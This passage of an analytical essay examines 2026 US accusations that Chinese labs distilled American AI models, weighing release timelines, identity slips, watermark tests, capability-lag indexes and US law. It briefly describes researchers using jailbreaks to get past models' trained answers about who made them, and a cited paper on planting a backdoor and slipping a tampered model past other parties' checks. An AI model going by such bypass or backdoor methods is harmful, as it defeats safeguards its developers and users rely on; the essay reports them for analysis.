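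Anthropic also has a stake in its claims. It argues in the same February post that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it has long supported, and it sent the June letter to senators ahead of a hearing on AI. Its counts should not be dismissed for that reason, since only Anthropic can see its own traffic and the agencies now accuse the same four companies. But it has not published the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check how it separated a laboratory's requests from a reseller's other business.

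### The dates in the DeepSeek accusation

According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, DeepSeek distilled twelve US models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. However, DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve models existed.

| US models on the agencies' list | Released | First DeepSeek release that could plausibly have used them |
|---|---|---|
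| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | The original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | R1 update, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Late May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | Early August 2025 | V3.2-Exp, September 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | End of September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

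The remaining two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not OpenAI product names. The first probably refers to GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, or GPT-4.1 mini, released in April 2025. The second probably refers to GPT-4.1 nano, also released in April 2025. So at most three of the twelve models could have helped to train the original R1.

If the agencies meant "R1" and "V3" as names for whole families of models, later versions explain much of the list, but the sentence is still wrong as written. The last R1 update came out in May 2025, only days after Claude Sonnet 4 and before four of the listed models existed. Only V3.2 came out late enough to have been trained on Sonnet 4.5's outputs, and it was released in December, well after the stated period ended in mid-2025. Either the period is wrong or some of the listed models are. The agencies may have listed every US model that DeepSeek's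 accounts had queried, and then added the names of DeepSeek's two best-known models.

This matters because R1's debut convinced many people that a Chinese company could reach the frontier cheaply, and the agencies are trying to correct that impression. They call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, though DeepSeek itself had said the figure excludes data costs. The only listed models DeepSeek could have used for the original R1 belong to the GPT-4 family, which did not write long reasoning before answering. OpenAI's o1, the obvious source of reasoning to copy, had been available in preview since September 2024 but is not on the list. DeepSeek may still have used answers from US models in 2024, as OpenAI suspected, but the advisory adds little evidence that it did.

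The case against DeepSeek's later models is stronger. Most of the listed models came out early enough to be used in training V3.1 or V3.2, and Anthropic separately traced requests to DeepSeek's researchers.

### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

Timing also matters in the Kimi K3 dispute. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, 37 days later. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government imposed export controls on the model on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. It restored access on 1 July. Customers could therefore use Fable for about 3 days in June and 15 in July before K3's launch.

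The agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable data to train K3. Given the timing, Lambert thinks Fable probably had no impact on K3 as a teacher, although it could help Moonshot's later models.

Moonshot could have collected plenty of data in the time available. At the daily rate Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, it would have gathered about 1.9 million exchanges in the first three days, and Lambert estimates that a whole dataset for supervised fine-tuning contains around a million prompts. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) gives Fable's price as $50 per million output tokens, so a million answers of 10,000 tokens each would have cost $500,000.

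Using the data in time would have been much harder. Given K3's size, Moonshot must have done most or all of its pretraining before Fable came out, and it had chosen an important part of the design long before. TMTPost's *China’s Moonshot AI Unveils Kimi K2 Thinking*, about a model from November 2025, mentions a new attention method that Moonshot planned to use in K3. *Kimi K3 — Research Notes*, a summary of Moonshot's technical report on Hugging Face, describes pretraining followed by supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning to produce nine specialist models, then on-policy distillation to merge them.

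If Moonshot collected answers in June, it would have had about five weeks for everything after the first of these steps. That is possible, but Moonshot would have needed to have its prompts ready and to rebuild the start of its training recipe around a model that had just appeared. If it collected answers in July, it would have had two weeks at most, enough to improve a weak skill near the end of training or to have Fable grade some of K3's answers, but hardly enough to repeat the whole process.

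Lambert therefore seems closer to the truth about how much Fable influenced K3, though he relied on dates and had no access to Anthropic's records. The agencies could still be right about what Moonshot took. "Significant" may describe the amount of data rather than its effect, and Moonshot could have gathered a lot of Fable text too late for it to affect K3 much.

Older Claude models are better candidates for K3's teachers. Anthropic had already attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot by February, five months before K3. Yet among Claude models, the agencies' list for Moonshot goes from Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, straight to Fable 5. It omits Opus 4.5 through 4.8, which came out in between and would have suited K3's schedule best. CyberScoop counts 18 models on the list, but two of the entries, Nano Banana and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, are the same model. The list also includes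 GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone may download.

In his post, Kratsios also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and of using others in Thailand. If Moonshot had more computing power than US export rules were meant to allow, that could explain some of the progress on K3 that he attributed to distillation. Moonshot credits better engineering, saying that changes to K3's design and training made training about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

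In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged the model "somewhat distilled" and thought its post-training was closer to the frontier than its pretraining. Distillation would produce that pattern, since a rival's outputs can replace part of post-training but little of pretraining. A company with good researchers and too few chips would produce the same pattern even without distillation.

The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that K3's weak results in cybersecurity and maths could be another sign of distillation. The cybersecurity result is consistent with this, because Anthropic blocks many cybersecurity requests to Fable and passes them to the older Opus 4.8, so a distiller would have got few of Fable's own answers. The maths result is harder to explain this way, because the agencies list maths among the skills that Moonshot set out to copy, and a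 successful campaign should have made K3 better at it.

### Models that call themselves Claude

In January 2026, users noticed that Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. The AI Daily Brief reported that K3 also did this when asked about the weather in New York.

A team led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences systematically tested models for signs of distillation. They used jailbreaks to bypass the models' trained answers about who made them, then scored how readily each one gave a false identity. Output from Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified the model as Claude, and output from DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. Those two and Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus scored at or near the top of the team's scale of suspected distillation, according to Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation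 for Military Use*, a review for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute.

These slips show that a model's training data included text in which an assistant called itself Claude or ChatGPT, but not where that text came from. People post conversations with chatbots online, and DeepSeek says its web data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, which could explain V3's result without any use of the API. Lambert thinks Chinese models call themselves Claude because of distillation, specifically on reasoning text that developers obtained by working around the API's restrictions. If he is right, the slips are evidence of covert access, but they still don't show how much Claude text a developer used or what the model gained from it. They also can't settle the K3 dispute, because a model could call itself Claude whether it was trained on text from an older Opus or from Fable.

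### Watermarks

On 21 July 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the government had found watermarks from US models in many Chinese models. If he meant statistical watermarks, they could be much better evidence of distillation than what a model calls itself.

In one common watermark design, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model chooses words from the favoured half slightly more often than chance. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can detect it by counting the words from the favoured halves. Cheung cites research showing that a student model trained on a teacher's text can inherit this preference. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 words written by a suspect model. A model that had never seen the watermarked text should choose about 5,000 from the favoured halves, with a standard deviation of 50. If the suspect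 model chose 5,200, that would be four standard deviations higher, and a result at least that high would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests.

Such a test could also help establish dates if the provider gave each model its own key. A mark specific to Fable in K3's output would show that Fable's text had reached K3's training data, but not whether the text came from a covert campaign or from users' online posts.

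Bessent did not name the models or describe a test. Officials sometimes use "watermark" loosely, so he may have meant only that Chinese models call themselves Claude. Moonshot has published K3's weights, so a US provider with a watermark key could check the model for its watermark without Moonshot's cooperation and publish the result.

### What Chinese researchers have published

Cheung reviewed dozens of Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 and found researchers openly describing how they distilled Western models. In one case, members of a military unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train smaller models that summarise computer code, and found no significant difference in the summaries' accuracy or completeness. In another, researchers at Xidian University worked with a counterterrorism laboratory of China's armed police. They collected eight answers to each question from an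 OpenAI model, corrected the weaker ones by hand and trained their own model on the result.

The papers are good evidence that people in Chinese military research have trained models on the outputs of American models, probably against the providers' terms. They are much weaker evidence about the six companies in the advisory. Most describe small academic projects with narrow tasks and, by Cheung's own account, American models from 2023 and 2024. Copying GPT-3.5's summaries of code is far from enough to build a rival to Fable.

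Some of the papers Cheung cites are about other subjects. Cheung cites one from the University of Science and Technology of China to show that researchers are working to hide distillation from a model's owner. Its title describes a backdoor attack in federated learning, where several parties train one model together and an attacker plants a hidden behaviour in it. The attacker uses distillation to get a tampered model past the other parties' checks, not to copy a rival's model through its API. Several footnotes also appear to have been swapped. For example, the one for a classifier distilled from Claude gives the title of a paper on attacks against military command systems.

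Cheung writes that distillation of Western models plays an important but "not decisive" role in Chinese AI. Almost six weeks later, the agencies reached a stronger conclusion, calling distillation the core of the six companies' strategy.

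## How far followers trail the leaders, and whether distillation explains it

Outsiders don't know how much copied text went into the accused companies' models, but they can test the models. Researchers have used such tests to estimate how many months Chinese and open-weight developers trail the leading US companies.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test is a poor measure of progress over several years, because models soon get nearly everything right and the test stops separating them. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, therefore combines many tests into one scale. A pseudonymous writer, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the method, which comes from the statistics of scoring exams. Each model has a capability C. Each test has a difficulty D, the capability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope s, which measures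 how sharply scores rise with capability:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(C − D)))

If a test has a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.15, a model with a capability of 155 should score 50% on it, and a model 8 points lower should score about 23%. Epoch AI chooses these values for all models and tests together so that the expected scores fit the real ones as closely as possible. Two models can then be compared on the same scale even if they were scored on different tests.

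GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with a range of four to 14 months. It puts the average lag since January 2026 for open-weight models from any country at four months, or 8 points.

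Those last two figures don't match well. At 14 points a year, 8 points is almost seven months of progress. Kimi K2.6, the strongest open model in Epoch AI's data for that spring, scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. So four months looks like a low estimate. The scores are also imprecise, since Epoch AI's range for K2.6 runs from about 148 to 159, which is more than nine months of progress at the frontier.

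### Kimi K3 and the months since

Before Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, US policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that the US led China in AI by six to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 beat Claude Fable 5 in a ranking of front-end coding. It scored 13 points higher than K2.6 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) and placed third. In Moonshot's own results on 35 tests, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 but Fable 5 on only 12.

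K3 did less well on the ECI, where scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 from the first available results. That score is between those of two OpenAI models released 4.4 and 5.3 months before K3. The same comparison on Artificial Analysis's index gives a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months. That index gave 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where K3 is strong. K3 is much weaker in advanced mathematics. It solved about 39% of the hardest problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath, while some US models solved close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

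These lags are measured backwards, from a follower's model to the date when the leaders had one as good. Measuring forwards, from a leader's model to the date when followers match it, gives a longer lag. By scaling01's estimate, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would score about 161, and Chinese models would reach that level in March 2027, 11 months later. Both kinds of lag are counted from a public announcement, but Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos by 24 February.

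The gap seems to have widened since the summer. On 8 December, Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that no Chinese model remained in Artificial Analysis's top ten. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. In January the gap was 4 points. Much of the increase may come from a new version of the index, which gives 60% of its weight to unpublished questions and 55% to complex agent tasks. But the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in just over a month, as the best US score rose by 7 and the best Chinese score by 1. This recent growth looks real, although it covers only one round of releases.

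### Tests that developers cannot practise on

Developers can train on tasks that closely resemble a public test, and sometimes the test questions end up in their training data. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, finds that open models trail closed ones by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. It covers 17 tests and about 110 comparisons. For each test, it sets thresholds, usually every 5 percentage points, and counts the months between the first closed model to cross a threshold and the first open one.

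The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a larger discrepancy for one model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, from April 2026. DeepSeek's published results put it about two months behind the frontier, but CAISI (2026) put it eight months behind, at the level of GPT-5, using tests it had chosen before seeing any results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put GLM-5.2, released in June, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent. PortBench, an unpublished benchmark that CAISI built, tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another language.

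| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (maths, public) | 97.1 | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, public) | 90.4 | 91.4 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 73.6 | 75.3 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 43.8 | 41.7 | 78.0 |

GPT-5.5 leads GLM-5.2 by 6 points on the public software test and by 36 on the private one, PortBench. Secrecy may not explain the whole difference, since PortBench is also harder, which gives strong models more room to pull ahead. Private testing can also put open models at a disadvantage, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose copies sometimes perform slightly worse. CAISI avoided this by running the models on machines it rented.

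CAISI and Epoch AI both rely on statistical methods developed for human exams. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that data from AI tests often differ from the exam data these methods were designed for. CAISI had only 35 models to fit, far fewer than the number of people who take a typical national exam. The estimates are more useful for comparing kinds of test than for determining whether a lag is six months or eight.

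### Whether followers are catching up faster

SemiAnalysis divides the history of language models into three periods and measures how long open models took to match the first closed models of each. In the first, Meta's Llama 3.1 overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, almost 17 months after GPT-3.5 Turbo was released. In the second, an update to DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's first reasoning model after 8.5 months. In the third, which covers models that work as agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. On these figures, the time to catch up has roughly halved with each period.

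The LessWrong analysis found nearly the opposite, with the gap smallest around R1's debut in January 2025 and growing since. Much of the disagreement comes from how each side dates R1. The LessWrong analysis counts the several thresholds R1 crossed 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview, while SemiAnalysis uses the May 2025 update, which matched o1-preview's combined score. If the lag in the reasoning period was 4.3 months instead of 8.5, the later lags of 4.8 and six months are no improvement.

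SemiAnalysis also used mostly public tests, and notes that developers can easily tune models to them. K3 beat Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's combined score, but SemiAnalysis's own staff still prefer Fable for daily work. The evidence that the gap is narrowing looks stronger in cybersecurity, because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses its own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

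### Other reasons a follower might keep up

Any company that studies its rivals' releases, works out what changed and trains a new model will stay some months behind, whether it learned from their models' answers, their papers or their former staff. A narrowing gap would show that followers were improving faster than leaders, but not why.

Ideas have spread quickly without distillation. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories built reasoning models within months, some with several times less computing power. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, so its customers could not have bought examples of it. Knowing that the approach worked may have been enough to make rivals focus on it.

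Followers have also made their own improvements. DeepSeek developed a form of attention that uses less memory and a method of reinforcement learning that takes less computing. It published both, which let other open developers adopt them. A Chinese company doesn't need an Anthropic account to learn from its domestic competitors' open models. Thinking Machines also learned from open models for Inkling. But companies' own claims of efficiency deserve some caution. Z.AI says a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models three or four times its size. Artificial Analysis gives GLM-5.4 42 points, 5 fewer than MiniMax-M4. Huxiu reports that GLM-5.4 costs $5.08 per task on Artificial Analysis's tests, about five times as much as OpenAI's higher-scoring GPT-6.2 Sol.

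Access to more chips is a strong candidate for explaining K3's performance. The Information reported that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in K3's development, according to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026). K3 is almost twice the size of DeepSeek's V4, and larger models generally do better. The essay *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* argues that K3 performs in practice about as well as one would have expected from a Kimi model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and notes that its preliminary ECI score lies exactly on the Chinese trend line. K3's performance therefore doesn't require a special explanation, such as sudden distillation from Fable. However, years of distillation may have contributed to the trend line itself, so K3's place on it cannot rule out that distillation helped.

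If private tests show twice the lag that public ones do, some of the apparent convergence also comes from tuning models to public tests. Distillation could contribute to this, since a company can buy a rival model's answers to questions that resemble a test, but it can also build practice tasks itself.

#### A prediction about cybersecurity

Most of these explanations predict the same overall lag, but scaling01 proposes a way to distinguish distillation from the rest. US companies block many requests about hacking and biological weapons, so a model that owes much of its skill to distillation should be weaker in those areas than elsewhere.

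K3 fits the prediction. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 tasks based on real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the best US models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best US models reached between steps 28 and 29.

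GLM-5.2 does not fit this pattern. CAISI found that its cyber skills matched those of a model released four months earlier, while its overall capability matched that of one released six months earlier. It was therefore closer to the frontier in cyber, the subject that US companies guard, than it was overall. scaling01 argued the reverse by comparing its performance in simulated network attacks with coding scores that Z.AI had published itself, which are probably too high. The agencies accuse both Z.AI and Moonshot of distillation, but the test gives opposite results for the two.

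### Keeping pace with a tenth of the computing

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI considers whether inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the leaders' outputs could make up for such a difference. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer company more than the richer one.

Epoch AI doubts that invention explains how closely followers trail the leaders. A shortage of chips pushes a company to use them well, but a richer rival can test more ideas, and at the scale where they matter. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs. Copying methods helps leaders as well as followers, because leaders read their followers' papers. It also takes time, since even a follower that fully understood a new model on the day of its release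 would need perhaps three months to train its own.

Distillation favours the follower more clearly, and Epoch AI considers it the most convincing of the three. Olmo 3, an open model from Ai2, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text. Its training also included other improvements, so sixfold is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the ones they learned from, yet people who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. The first example is a saving in text and the second a saving in parameters, and neither converts neatly into a saving in computing. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can reduce the computing needed for broad capabilities severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

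The estimated saving from distillation depends heavily on the skill being tested. When DeepSeek trained Qwen models on R1's answers, the apparent saving in pretraining was several-fold on science questions and more than a hundredfold on a maths test. OpenAI's distilled models tend to do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts, so an average over a few popular tests may overstate what a distilled model has learned.

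### The delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

The closest thing to an experiment began in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic made distillation harder. If followers depend on distillation, their next models should arrive late or disappoint. Reuters reported on 26 November that this had started to happen, in a story The Business Times carried as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the model was delayed, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to one person familiar with the matter.

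Z.AI still hoped to finish training GLM-5.5 and release it by the end of the year, about a month late. Other causes would also contribute to that delay. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, and a company's first training run at a new size can easily slip by a month. The source also had no evident way to separate the safeguards' effect from that of other causes. Z.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters.

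The same report gives a much larger figure for the effect of losing computing power. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and expects that to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. A US rule restricting Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres took effect on 19 November. That was too late to explain much of Z.AI's existing delay, but the source said the rule could push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later. It will be hard to tell how much each of the two causes contributes to delays after the rule took effect.

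People close to these companies attribute a delay of about a month to tighter distillation safeguards and six months or more to the loss of overseas chips. The comparison understates the importance of distillation in one respect, because the chip figure assumes a complete loss while the safeguards only partly cut off distillation. Moonshot, for example, has turned to distilling Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). All of these details come from anonymous sources, and insiders at a Chinese laboratory might have reasons to blame Washington for a late product.

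### How many months distillation could save

Epoch AI's guess about computing can be turned into time. Suppose distillation lets a follower reach some level of capability with k times less computing. Without it, the follower would have to wait until better methods and more chips made up the difference. If these together multiply what it can do by g each year, the wait is:

Months saved = 12 × log k / log g

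By RAND's figure, better methods halve the computing needed for a given result about every eight months, so g is about 2.8 from methods alone. If the follower's computing supply also doubles every year, g is about 5.7.

| Saving in computing (k) | Months saved, better methods only | Months saved, computing also doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 | 5 |
| 3 times | 13 | 8 |
| 6 times | 21 | 12 |
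| 10 times | 27 | 16 |

A threefold saving in computing gains a follower eight to 13 months. The sixfold row is an upper limit, given how Olmo 3's developers achieved that saving, and Epoch AI thinks a tenfold saving is unlikely. The calculation assumes that a lack of computing holds the follower back. If the follower is waiting for training environments or expert staff, as Millidge believes is usual, reducing the computing needed for training saves less time than the table suggests.

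The table also provides the best argument that distillation saves a lot of time. A follower with the leaders' methods and a tenth of their computing should be 16 to 27 months behind, but the measured lag is about five to eight months. That leaves a difference of eight to 22 months to explain. Followers' own engineering, chips abroad and tuning to tests account for some of it, and distillation would have to account for nearly all of it, under the slower growth assumption, to have saved close to two years.

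Developers who trained models without a rival's answers have not fallen years behind either. Microsoft compares its MAI-Thinking-1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose ECI score the frontier had passed in November 2025, so on Microsoft's account the company was at most a little over a year behind. Microsoft is an imperfect comparison because it has far more chips than a Chinese start-up. DeepSeek had fewer, and its R1-Zero, which trained on no rival's output except the ChatGPT text in its web data, came four months after o1-preview.

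These data are consistent with a time saving of about a month to a little over a year for a general-purpose model, and the lower half of that range seems more likely to me.

If distillation had saved the makers of Kimi K3 two years, then without it they would have been releasing something like GPT-4 in the summer of 2026, which is hard to believe of companies with their engineers and chips. "Years of research" may fairly describe the work behind a leader's answers, but a follower would not have had to repeat all of it. Distillation may save more time on a narrow skill that the follower's own model almost entirely lacks, and that saving would hardly show up in the overall indexes.

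## What US law protects in a model and its outputs

US officials and AI companies often describe covert distillation as theft of intellectual property. If a company opens accounts with a US developer under a false name, pays for a million answers and trains a rival model on them, the false name is a bigger problem under current US law than the training. But no court appears to have ruled on such a case. The trade secret lawyer Sarah Tishler told the *New York Times* in June 2026 that it was not clear whether distillation is illegal, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*.

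### Copyright and patents

To win a copyright case, a developer must own a valid copyright and show that the rival copied original expression. The work also needs a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture that he said his AI system had made by itself, naming the system as the author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, decided in March 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register it. The court did not decide how much a person must contribute to count as the author. In January 2025, the Copyright Office had concluded that prompts alone are generally not enough, according to Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*. The Office also rejected the argument that foreign competition, including distillation of US models, required a change in the law.

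In the example, a model rather than the developer's staff wrote all million answers, so there is probably no copyright to infringe. A customer who heavily edits a model's text may own a copyright in the result, but this doesn't help the developer. Variant, an investment firm that sees distillation as a check on the largest developers, points out in *License to Distill* that Anthropic's terms assign any rights in an answer to the customer, which here is the distiller.

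The developer could argue instead that the answers derive from something else it owns. Copyright protects software code, but Sokhansanj notes that distillation copies none of it. Variant finds claims based on the weights or the training data weak. A training process sets the weights, and copyright doesn't cover processes or methods of operation. Copyright can protect a collection of data if somebody selected and arranged it creatively, but a model's answers don't reveal that selection, and most of the material belongs to other people. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking the technical locks that protect copyrighted works, so the developer can't use it without such a work.

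Even if the copyright were valid, the rival could still argue fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* compares distillation with the reverse engineering that courts allowed in *Sega v. Accolade* and *Sony v. Connectix*, where the defendants wanted to learn how a product worked rather than copy its expression.

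The developer's best precedent is a September 2026 ruling about a legal search engine. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross, each with a legal question and several passages from court opinions, labelled by how well they answered it. The writers framed the questions using thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of legal points by Thomson Reuters' editors. Ross took training examples from a competitor's product, much as a distiller does.

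In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held for the Third Circuit appeals court that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair. Ross had aimed to compete directly and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. The ruling upheld a lower court's decision about 2,243 headnotes. According to Jenner & Block's *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*, the lower court had found that purpose and market effect favoured Thomson Reuters, and that the other two fair-use factors favoured Ross but mattered less.

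Thomson Reuters argued on appeal that Ross had harmed its exclusive ability to train its own AI tools on the headnotes, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. An AI developer could make a similar argument about distillation, because developers also train smaller models on their own larger models' answers. But people wrote the headnotes, so the ruling doesn't help a developer establish a copyright in those answers.

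The ruling's reach is uncertain for other reasons too. Ross's system only retrieved passages from public court opinions and wrote nothing new. The judges carefully distinguished it from generative AI, but lawyers expect litigants in generative AI cases to test the reasoning almost at once, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of merger, the doctrine that denies copyright when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

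Patents add little protection. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, even if they worked it out independently. But buying a model's answers doesn't in itself carry out a patented method, as Sokhansanj points out, and the leading developers have not alleged that it does. Guan adds in *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation* that patents in this area seldom survive a challenge. Courts reject many software patents as abstract ideas, and a patent has to explain the invention well enough for others to reproduce it. A developer would therefore have to publish the know-how it wants to keep from rivals.

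### Contract

A contract claim needs an agreement, a breach and a resulting loss. Anthropic's terms, as Variant quotes them, forbid customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". They also require accurate account information and forbid customers from reselling access or bypassing Anthropic's protections. The company in the example accepted such terms when it opened its accounts, regardless of the name it gave, and it broke the rules on both training and access.

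The rule on training is harder to enforce than the rules on access. Federal copyright law preempts (overrides) state-law claims that are really copyright claims under another name. Contract claims arise under state law, so copyright law can preempt them, even when nobody holds a copyright in the text. A developer that has no copyright in its answers, and has given its customers whatever rights exist, is using its terms to create a right to stop copying. A court might decide that standard terms offered to everyone can't create such a right. The rules on access are safer because they concern how a customer behaves rather than what it copies.

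If the developer relies on those rules, though, it has to show a loss that came from the access. When the social network X sued the data company Bright Data for scraping its site, the court accepted that X's terms bound Bright Data but dismissed the contract claim. The only loss X described came from the scraping and sale of data, and the court held that copyright law preempted a claim for that loss. A developer would be in a similar position against a distiller that paid full API prices, because it would have received its usual price for every answer. It would have a stronger claim against a company that bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams, which US agencies allege has happened. The developer could then claim the difference between the price of the subscriptions and the API price of the same answers.

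Variant also suggests that a court might refuse on antitrust grounds to enforce the ban on training competing models. The distiller would have to prove that the ban harms competition, which is difficult when distillers can buy answers from several developers.

A contract normally binds only those who agreed to it. If a Chinese developer buys Claude's answers from a transfer station to train its own model, Anthropic has a contract with the reseller but perhaps not with the developer. To enforce the contract against the developer, Anthropic would have to show that the two acted together. It might also sue the developer for tortious interference, meaning that the developer induced the reseller to break its contract. Thomson Reuters brought a tortious interference claim against Ross alongside its copyright claim, but the Third Circuit ruled only on copyright.

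Variant expects that US developers could win judgments against Chinese laboratories but could rarely enforce them. The Center for Data Innovation, a US think tank, sees the same problem with criminal charges against people in China, even if investigators can identify them. A company with American property or customers is easier to reach, so Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, has more to lose from a US lawsuit than a laboratory with no business in the US. The weakness of private suits helps explain why a House committee has backed a bill, described in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, that would authorise sanctions.

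### Trade secrets

The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets the owner of a trade secret sue anyone who acquires it by improper means. According to *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, information is a trade secret if it has economic value, others don't generally know it and can't work it out by proper means, and its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

The statute lists misrepresentation among the improper means, which fits a company that gave a false name. But it excludes reverse engineering, which the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) describes as lawfully buying a product, taking it apart and working out how to rebuild it. A customer who honestly buys a model's answers and studies them has a good claim to this exclusion, and a much stronger one than a customer who lied to get them. If a customer gives its real name but breaks a term against training rival models,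 the outcome is an open question, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*.

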